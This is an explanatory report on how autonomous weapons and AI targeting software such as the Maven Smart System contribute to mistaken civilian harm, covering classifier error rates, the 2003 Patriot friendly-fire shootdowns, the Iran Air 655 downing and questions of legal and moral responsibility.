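# Mistaken harm by autonomous systems: how wrong information leads to civilian deaths, and who answers for it

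## The systems, the people who run them, and the basic rules

Mistaken harm in war is the death or injury of people who were not lawful targets, in an attack based on a false belief about what it would hit. Armed forces have always made such mistakes, but autonomous weapons and targeting software add new ways to make them, because sensors, image-recognition programs and databases now supply much of the information behind an attack. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg News story on NDTV. If the planners mistook the school for part of the base, the strike raises the questions of how they came to believe that and who must answer for the deaths.

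### Autonomous weapons and the American definition

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This definition, the one writers cite most often, comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A weapon that an operator watches and can override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without further input from the operator. The first edition (2012) used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference to the meaning.

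The definition is broad enough to cover weapons that have existed for decades, as the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, including missiles that home in on radar signals, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines (which the directive excludes from its scope). A purely mechanical device can qualify. Narrower definitions also have drawbacks. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A United Nations group of government experts has since agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that stays close to the American one and adds that the system can attack "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object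 that this is still far too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground.

The term remains unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the disagreement as a serious gap at a time when the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons. The broad definition is more useful for studying mistakes because even an unsophisticated weapon can hit the wrong people.

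Contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded. Two large groups are exempt from this review: weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

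On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version was publicly known by early October, so the January 2023 text is still the one to cite. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a bill that would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. The House committee's version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide, and Liang calls final passage uncertain.

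### Decision support and the Maven Smart System

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who decides whether to attack. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that began in 2017 with software for spotting objects in drone video.

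Maven puts satellite images, drone video, other sensor readings, intelligence reports, records of known sites and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. Image-recognition models mark whatever resembles a vehicle, a missile launcher or some other object of military interest. A user can view the image behind a mark, nominate the object as a target and send it on for approval. The software can also propose which aircraft or artillery battery should carry out the attack. If an officer with the authority to approve the attack does so, a crew elsewhere carries it out.

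NDTV quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". But the same story describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and never published, which outlines an expected move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in whether a person approves each target, but that difference matters less when the person has little time to decide. Suppose a program proposes 120 targets in an hour and one officer must approve or reject each of them. She has thirty seconds per target, which is enough to read a label and glance at an image, both selected by the program, but not to look for a newer image or telephone the unit that collected the old one. If she approves all 120, the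 bombs fall where they would have fallen if the program had controlled the weapons itself. Her program still counts as decision support, however, and the directive does not cover systems that are not weapon systems.

Some analysts conclude that the definition should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the whole sequence from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) observes that software influences commanders even earlier. A program that only combines sensor feeds into a common picture recommends nothing, but it still affects what the commander thinks and therefore decides. The paper also notes that this is true of every piece of information a commander reads.

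The two categories are still worth distinguishing because the officer with thirty seconds can refuse or insist on more time, and a superior chose the pace at which she works. Once a crew has launched an autonomous weapon that it cannot recall, nobody can refuse or insist on more time. But autonomy comes in degrees, and the risk of a mistake is better judged by what a person could have checked before the attack, and how long that person had, than by the category.

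### From information to attack

The targeting process is the series of steps from collecting information to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. The latest public edition of the American doctrine, from 2018, sets out six steps, and other Western forces follow similar ones. A hypothetical target is a warehouse that an army once used to store ammunition.

The commander first sets objectives and guidance: what the attacks should achieve, which kinds of object the force may attack, and who must approve an attack that endangers civilians. Errors at this stage affect every later one. If the commander defines "ammunition store" loosely, or demands more targets a day than the staff can check, later mistakes become likely.

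The next step is target development, in which analysts use software such as Maven to gather information about possible targets. They test the intelligence behind each one and assess whether the law and the commander's guidance permit the attack. They also check the targets against a no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other protected places. More people can make mistakes at this step than at any other. A data supplier, the agency or contractor that provides images, maps and site records, can deliver a file with the wrong coordinates or an outdated description. The designer of an image-recognition model may have trained it on pictures that look little like the country where the force now uses it. The operator who reads the result may mistake a weak match for a strong one.

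Planners then choose a weapon and estimate what the explosion will do to people nearby. The estimate depends on a designer's model of blast and fragments, and on a data supplier's figures for how many people live or work in the area at the time of the attack. If the figures are for daytime and the attack happens at night, the estimate will be wrong even if the planner calculates it correctly.

When the commander decides and assigns forces, the only information they have about the warehouse may be a name, a set of coordinates and a casualty estimate. The staff may have left out their doubts. The commander may also fail to ask how old the information is, which is a different kind of error from believing a false answer.

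The unit that receives the order plans the mission and carries it out. An operator can mistype a coordinate, or go ahead even though the live video contradicts the file. An autonomous weapon selects its individual target after launch. The commander approves a kind of target, an area and a period of time, and the software chooses the target within those limits, so a design flaw can take effect after the last human check. To address this, the Department of Defense requires that a weapon complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else break off or obtain further input. This rule limits where and when a mistake can cause harm, but it doesn't protect a civilian truck inside the area.

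Assessment is the last step, when the force examines what it hit and whom it harmed. An error at this step kills no one in the attack under review, but it can contribute to a later one. If an analyst wrongly records "ammunition store destroyed" without checking, the entry stays in the database and can be used to support an attack on a similar building.

For targets that appear at short notice, forces compress all of this into minutes. According to NDTV, the 2026 doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and "increase the tempo of operations". Every later step is a chance to catch an earlier error, so whether faster software makes mistakes more common depends on how staff use the time it saves.

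### What counts as a mistake

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply at each of these steps. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the three rules most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual contains versions of all three.

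In a mistaken attack, the weapon works and hits the place its users chose, but they are wrong about what is there. For example, they bomb a warehouse to destroy the ammunition inside, but the army moved the ammunition out last year and displaced families moved in. People confuse this with three other kinds of harm. If the attackers know that families live in the warehouse and bomb it to kill them, that is a deliberate attack on civilians and violates distinction. If the warehouse does hold ammunition, and the attackers know that a family lives next door but judge that the likely deaths are not excessive, they have foreseen and accepted those deaths, and the attack's legality depends on proportionality. If the ammunition is there but a fin on the bomb jams and the bomb lands in a market, the deaths result from a malfunction, not from a false belief about the target.

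Real cases do not always fit one category. Attackers who expect two civilian deaths and cause forty have foreseen some of the harm and been mistaken about the rest. Software errors are harder to place. The 2012 edition of the directive, in the extract published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists causes of "failure", including human error, poor interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattack. The 2023 edition has a similar list. Such a list suits engineers, who want to prevent wrong attacks whatever their cause, but it is less helpful for assigning fault. Investigators can trace a jammed fin to a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. When a program labels a bus as an army truck, it has usually done what its training led it to do, so they have to look to the people who trained it, tested it and relied on it.

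A related weakness is that the directive's stated aim is to prevent "unintended engagements." That does not cover an officer who orders a strike on the wrong building, because the officer intended to hit it.

Outsiders cannot tell from the damage alone whether a strike was a mistake, because that depends on what the attackers believed. A government can also claim a mistake to hide something worse. Investigators need to know what information was on the screen, where it came from and who saw it. The Senate committee's draft, as Liang describes it, would require autonomous systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

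### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for the deaths in the warehouse means asking at least four questions. One is who and what caused the deaths. The causes include the clerk who two years ago recorded the building as an ammunition store, the image-recognition model, the officer who approved the strike and the crew that released the bomb.

Moral blame is narrower. The clerk's entry was true when it was made, and if another office was responsible for updating it, the clerk did nothing wrong. A commander who skipped a check to keep up the pace may deserve blame even though every form was in order.

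Legal liability depends on what the relevant body of law requires. A criminal court needs proof of the crime's mental element, such as intent or knowledge, so a person can be seriously to blame without being guilty of a crime. A state may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty.

Being made to answer for a harm means having to explain what happened, submit to an inquiry and accept the consequences for one's post or career. This duty can come with the position, whatever its holder did. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does. On that view, a general may have to answer for a strike she knew nothing about. Of the four senses, only the causal one fits a machine, since nobody can usefully blame a machine, try it or call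 it before an inquiry.

Official documents tend to use the word without specifying which of these senses they mean. The directive's principles state that personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", but do not say whether a designer whose model mislabels a bus faces a reprimand, a lawsuit or only a request for an explanation. The White House memorandum uses slightly stronger wording, keeping commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable". But the obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and it does not mention people whom American forces kill abroad by mistake.

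## Misperception: when a machine misidentifies what it sees

Misperception occurs when software misclassifies a real object that a working camera or radar has recorded. This error can lead to a mistaken attack. A newer image might correct an old database entry, but it does not fix misperception, because the error arises when the software interprets the image.

### From signal to label

When a drone films a road, each frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of every point. Detection separates the parts of the grid that may contain an object from the background, usually by drawing a box around them. If the software misses a vehicle at this stage, the later steps cannot process it.

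The software then measures features, the properties that distinguish one kind of object from another. In older systems, engineers chose these features. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A modern image-recognition model learns its own features from thousands of labelled pictures, and its developers often cannot say exactly what they are. Some may have no military meaning. For example, if most of the training pictures of tanks show sand, the model may treat sand as evidence of a tank.

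The model uses the features to compute a score for each possible label, such as 0.83 for "military truck" and 0.12 for "civilian lorry". The 0.83 can be read as a probability only if the developers have checked that about 83 of every 100 objects with that score are military trucks. That check holds only for conditions like those of the test.

The system acts on the score only if it reaches a set threshold. A mark appears over this truck on the operator's screen if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.90. The person who sets the threshold decides how many errors of each kind to accept.

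Finally, the software links detections from successive frames or radar sweeps into a track, the estimated path of a single object. It predicts where the object should appear next, adds the best-fitting new detection to the track, and keeps the same label. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for a hostile missile may not show how narrowly the object met the criteria.

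### How the label comes out wrong

An object's signature is the pattern it leaves in sensor data, such as its shape, heat or movement. Fighters and civilians often share a signature. They drive the same pickup trucks, and a farmer with a length of pipe on his shoulder can look like a man with a rocket launcher. A sharper camera may distinguish the pipe from a launcher, but it cannot show whose side a driver is on.

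A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 illustrates the problem. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

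On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the three men were labourers, as Barakat says, a person made the mistake by judging that a vehicle near the raid was a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it is unclear what else the commander knew.

A model's error rate holds only for images that resemble its training data. Snow, dust, a new camera, a steeper viewing angle or a country with different lorries can all raise it. The model's confidence scores may stay high even when it makes more mistakes, in which case an operator who has only the scores gets no warning.

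Enemies also try to deceive the software. They build decoys that look like launchers or tanks to its sensors, and they cover real ones to make them harder to recognise. Researchers have shown that adding small patterns a person would hardly notice to a picture can change the label a model gives it. Camouflage mostly leads to missed targets, but it can endanger civilians indirectly. If fighters hide rockets under ordinary lorry covers, the attacking force may start treating covered lorries as suspicious, even though most of them carry civilian goods such as vegetables or furniture.

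A track can also jump from one object to another. For example, if two cars stop side by side under a bridge, the software may lose both for a few seconds and attach the label "target" to the wrong one when they drive out. Nothing looks wrong afterwards, because the picture is clear and the track continues. Tracking is harder with several sensors, because the computers must work out whether dots on different radars are the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found in its review of the Patriot that American air-defence systems were a long way from doing this reliably.

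### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. In a hypothetical district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds flags as military 95 of the military vehicles and 495 of the civilian ones. Of its 590 flags, only 95, or about 16%, are correct.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged vehicle is military is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* is the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. Here that gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. The result depends heavily on *p*, which is a property of the district, not the software. In a column where half the vehicles are military, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

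Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged, of 100 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Original | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Very high | 40 | 10 | 80% |

At the highest setting, the software endangers few civilians but misses 60 of the 100 military vehicles. A commander who expects one of those vehicles to launch a missile at her troops will want a lower setting. The 495 false flags that result waste time if a flag prompts an analyst to look more closely, but they can kill the people in 495 vehicles if a flag releases a weapon.

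A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose another classifier, equally accurate, examines the 590 flagged vehicles using a different sensor. It also flags about 90 of the 95 military vehicles and about 25 of the 495 civilian ones, so 78% of the vehicles flagged twice are military. But if the second classifier uses the same image and was trained on the same pictures, it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and its agreement adds little. A human reviewer's agreement also adds little if the reviewer has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output.

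The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. In this district, a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99% of the vehicles correctly. The error rate of about 10% reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that listed suspected militants, refers to the people it marked, so it isn't comparable to the 5% error rate in the example.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

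During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. The dead were not civilians, but the official inquiries describe in unusual detail how a wrong label leads people to fire.

A Patriot battery combines a radar, computers and interceptor missiles. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. To avoid hitting friendly aircraft, crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded query and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically.

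At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 17,900 feet, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, received no reply and fired.

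The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

IFF should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit might not have shown. Ground staff had checked the equipment before take-off, yet the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery. The board judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

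The crew had about one minute to decide. They could fire, or they could wait and risk a missile strike on their own position. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, according to the board, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Nor could they easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. (The board says that the battery was operating "autonomously", by which it means cut off from the wider network. People still decided to fire.)

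Besides those above, the board's eight contributory factors included rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft, a return route planned without regard to the Patriots' field of fire, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's equipment. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The two inquiries are compatible, because the crew could have correctly followed procedures that were themselves flawed.

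On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the investigation summary that Central Command released 20 months later. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the other. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the command centre believed it "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

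The operators gave the two reports too much weight. Both batteries used the same type of radar and software, so a feature of the jet's flight that misled one could easily mislead the other. The first report had also put a missile track into the system before the second arrived. The published summary does not explain how anyone mistook a jet for something much faster. Central Command took no disciplinary action, and White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

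The Defense Science Board reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and it judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 flights. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put such shootdowns at 18% of Patriot engagements and called the rate unacceptable. That figure matches two aircraft among eleven targets. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong engagements.

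The board criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to a different war, one with heavy missile attacks and little time to think. It recommended giving operators more control, improving their displays and fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. Operators would also need skills they had partly lost. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

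### Accuracy in the field

Public figures for the accuracy of targeting software are scarce, and most describe models that developers have since replaced. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave one such figure for an experimental target-recognition program, in remarks that the news site Defense One reported in December 2021. The developers had trained the program on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When they gave it images from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Its own confidence scores implied about 90%, so they were useless as a warning when operators most needed one. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

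Early versions of Maven had a similar weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's findings, cites Manson's book as reporting that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10%. In 2024, Bloomberg reported figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. In March 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still cited a figure of roughly 60%.

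No newer field measurement of Maven appears to be public. Image recognition has improved considerably since the first models, so the old percentages are a poor guide to what the system can do now. They also don't measure how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, the error that matters most to civilians. A program that recognises 60% of tanks may also label one bus in ten as a tank, or one in ten thousand. Without that error rate, nobody outside the programme can calculate how many of its identifications are wrong.

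### Maven in Somalia

Even if the error rates are secret, researchers can examine whether civilian deaths changed when the software arrived. Shabibi attempted this for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before that month with those from the two years after.

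The records list 64 strikes before Maven and 153 after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. The rest came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with counts that small, chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

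Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, as could Maven, which was meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks.

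The study can therefore show a correlation but not a cause. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would have to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, but the information about which strikes used it is classified. The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a headline that is accurate about the order of events but may lead readers to infer a cause. Shabibi says, more carefully, that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. The counts support this, though they cannot rule out a modest benefit concealed by the looser rules.

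It is also unclear whether misperception was the problem in Somalia. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, so its terrain was better represented in the training data than most. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests lax procedures may have mattered at least as much as wrong labels.

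Officials occasionally disclose Maven's part in particular strikes. After American attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first public statement of its kind. Reports said that up to three civilians died in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A civilian was therefore harmed in a strike that Maven supported, but this does not establish that anything was misidentified, because an explosion at a correctly identified target can also kill someone nearby.

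### Whether machines misidentify less often than people

People also make these mistakes without software. The Defense Science Board's review covers a third case of friendly fire in 2003, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Analysts get tired, and they tend to see what they expect. A program can compare every image of a site with every earlier one, and apply the same standard at any hour.

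Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, applies this argument to Minab. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. This is plausible for a fixed site with years of imagery, where software would need to detect a new wall or entrance. But the claim is about what software might have done if analysts had used it to check the images, and it comes partly from unnamed sources in the same military circles. Albergotti also writes that the Pentagon designed most of its AI to identify unknown or moving targets, which are harder to check against older images.

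A fair comparison would give people and software the same images under the same time pressure, and count false alarms as well as missed targets. Soldiers did better than Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps' figures, but those covered one kind of object and an older version of the software. A newer version might well do better than the soldiers. Even so, better detection protects civilians only if someone can also establish who is inside a vehicle. At Barisha the software was better at detection than the human observers, which led to an attack on three men who may have been going home from work.

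The number of attacks matters as much as the error rate. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that analysts without software would misidentify two targets in every 100 but could prepare only 3,000 strikes in the same period. They would make 60 mistakes. Software that halved the error rate but made 13,500 strikes possible would lead to 135 mistakes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but a lower error rate alone would not make that true if the software also greatly increased the number of strikes.

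Machine errors are also more correlated than human ones. A tired analyst may mistake a bus for a troop carrier when a colleague would not. A model that makes this mistake will tend to repeat it wherever units use that model on similar buses. Developers can correct the error everywhere with a single update, but only if someone notices and reports it.

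## Operator error and too much trust in the machine

A person who reviews a machine's output can catch a wrong label before anyone fires, but can also introduce a mistake when the machine has made none. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020, killing 466 people in total. Official investigators attributed both misidentifications mainly to people rather than to a fault in the weapon. But the equipment determined what those people could see and how hard it was to notice an error.

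### Four kinds of operator error

An operator can set the system up wrongly, for example by typing a wrong coordinate, loading last week's identification codes or aligning a launcher so that it treats east as north. Crews in a hurry may skip the final check because the system already appears to work. Alarms seldom help, since the computer may have nothing to compare the setting with, and later readings are then all consistent with the error. If the crew expects an attack from the west and the wrong setting makes an aircraft appear there, the display also reinforces that belief.

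An operator can also misread a correct display, for example by reading the figure for the wrong aircraft. A single glance shows a position but not a trend, and an operator under time pressure may manage only one. An unrelated alarm can distract the operator at the wrong moment. Expectations matter most when a figure is ambiguous or half-remembered, because people tend to fill the gap with whatever fits their understanding of the situation.

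Sometimes the system labels a target wrongly and the operator approves it. With only seconds for each target, the operator has little besides the label to judge whether it is correct. A flashing red symbol makes refusal feel like the risky choice, even though approval is what kills people. If the last 40 labels were correct, the operator will expect the next one to be correct too.

Failing to stop an attack is harder to see afterwards because it consists of doing nothing. The supervisor of a weapon that fires unless someone intervenes has to notice the problem, decide and act before time runs out. People who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore alarms, including real ones. An onlooker may also assume that somebody with better equipment is already dealing with the problem.

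### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose long-range radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. At 06:47 Greenwich time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian military aircraft, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

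The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, drew on an unusually good source, the ship's magnetic tapes. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used the tapes to reconstruct, second by second, what the radar measured and which buttons the crew pressed. The data on the tapes differed from the crew's account on three points.

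| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760, consistent with a commercial flight | Also Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left | A descent, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |

The crew's first error was to misidentify the airliner. Standing orders required American ships in the Gulf to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and a sailor entered that label as the airliner crossed the coast. The airline timetables in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the captain commanded the ship in combat, were of little use because Flight 655 had left 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure.

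The identification supervisor then queried the aircraft with a separate device and announced that it was sending a military code. The device picked up replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had first set it to the Bandar Abbas area. The investigators thought it plausible that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis recorded no such code from the airliner. Within about a minute of the supervisor's report, another sailor had tagged the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on one of the large screens the officers watched.

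One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers had already obtained permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not respond to warnings. When it reached that distance, he held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might emit. The crew kept broadcasting warnings and got no reply.

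During the last minute or so, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. He later said he had used every gap on the voice circuit to keep the officers from forgetting the aircraft during the gunfight. By the end, according to the investigators, he was yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on as fact. The console in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it. He had worked with these men and found them reliable, and he told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

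Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. During that time he was also directing the fight with the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

### How the reports came apart from the data

The investigators never fully explained why the crew reported a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty called in after the hearings, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain that a fighter is attacking may reject data that do not fit and perceive what they expect an attack to look like. The crew had reasons to expect one. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters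 had taken off during a naval battle in the same waters that April. The theory is plausible but hard to test, since it would explain almost any wrong report that pointed towards an attack.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical account. Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and the computers merged the two tracks under 4131. The number 4474 then went to a distant American Navy jet. When Rogers asked for an update on 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

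Some details in the 1988 inquiry support this. For example, an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away that a British ship had reported as friendly. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew attributed to the airliner. But the reused number cannot easily explain everything. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes show the airliner passing through that height only after the missiles had hit it, as it fell into the sea. They may have seen the figure then and later remembered it as coming before the launch. That would explain the altitude they remembered, but not the warnings of a descent that others heard before the launch.

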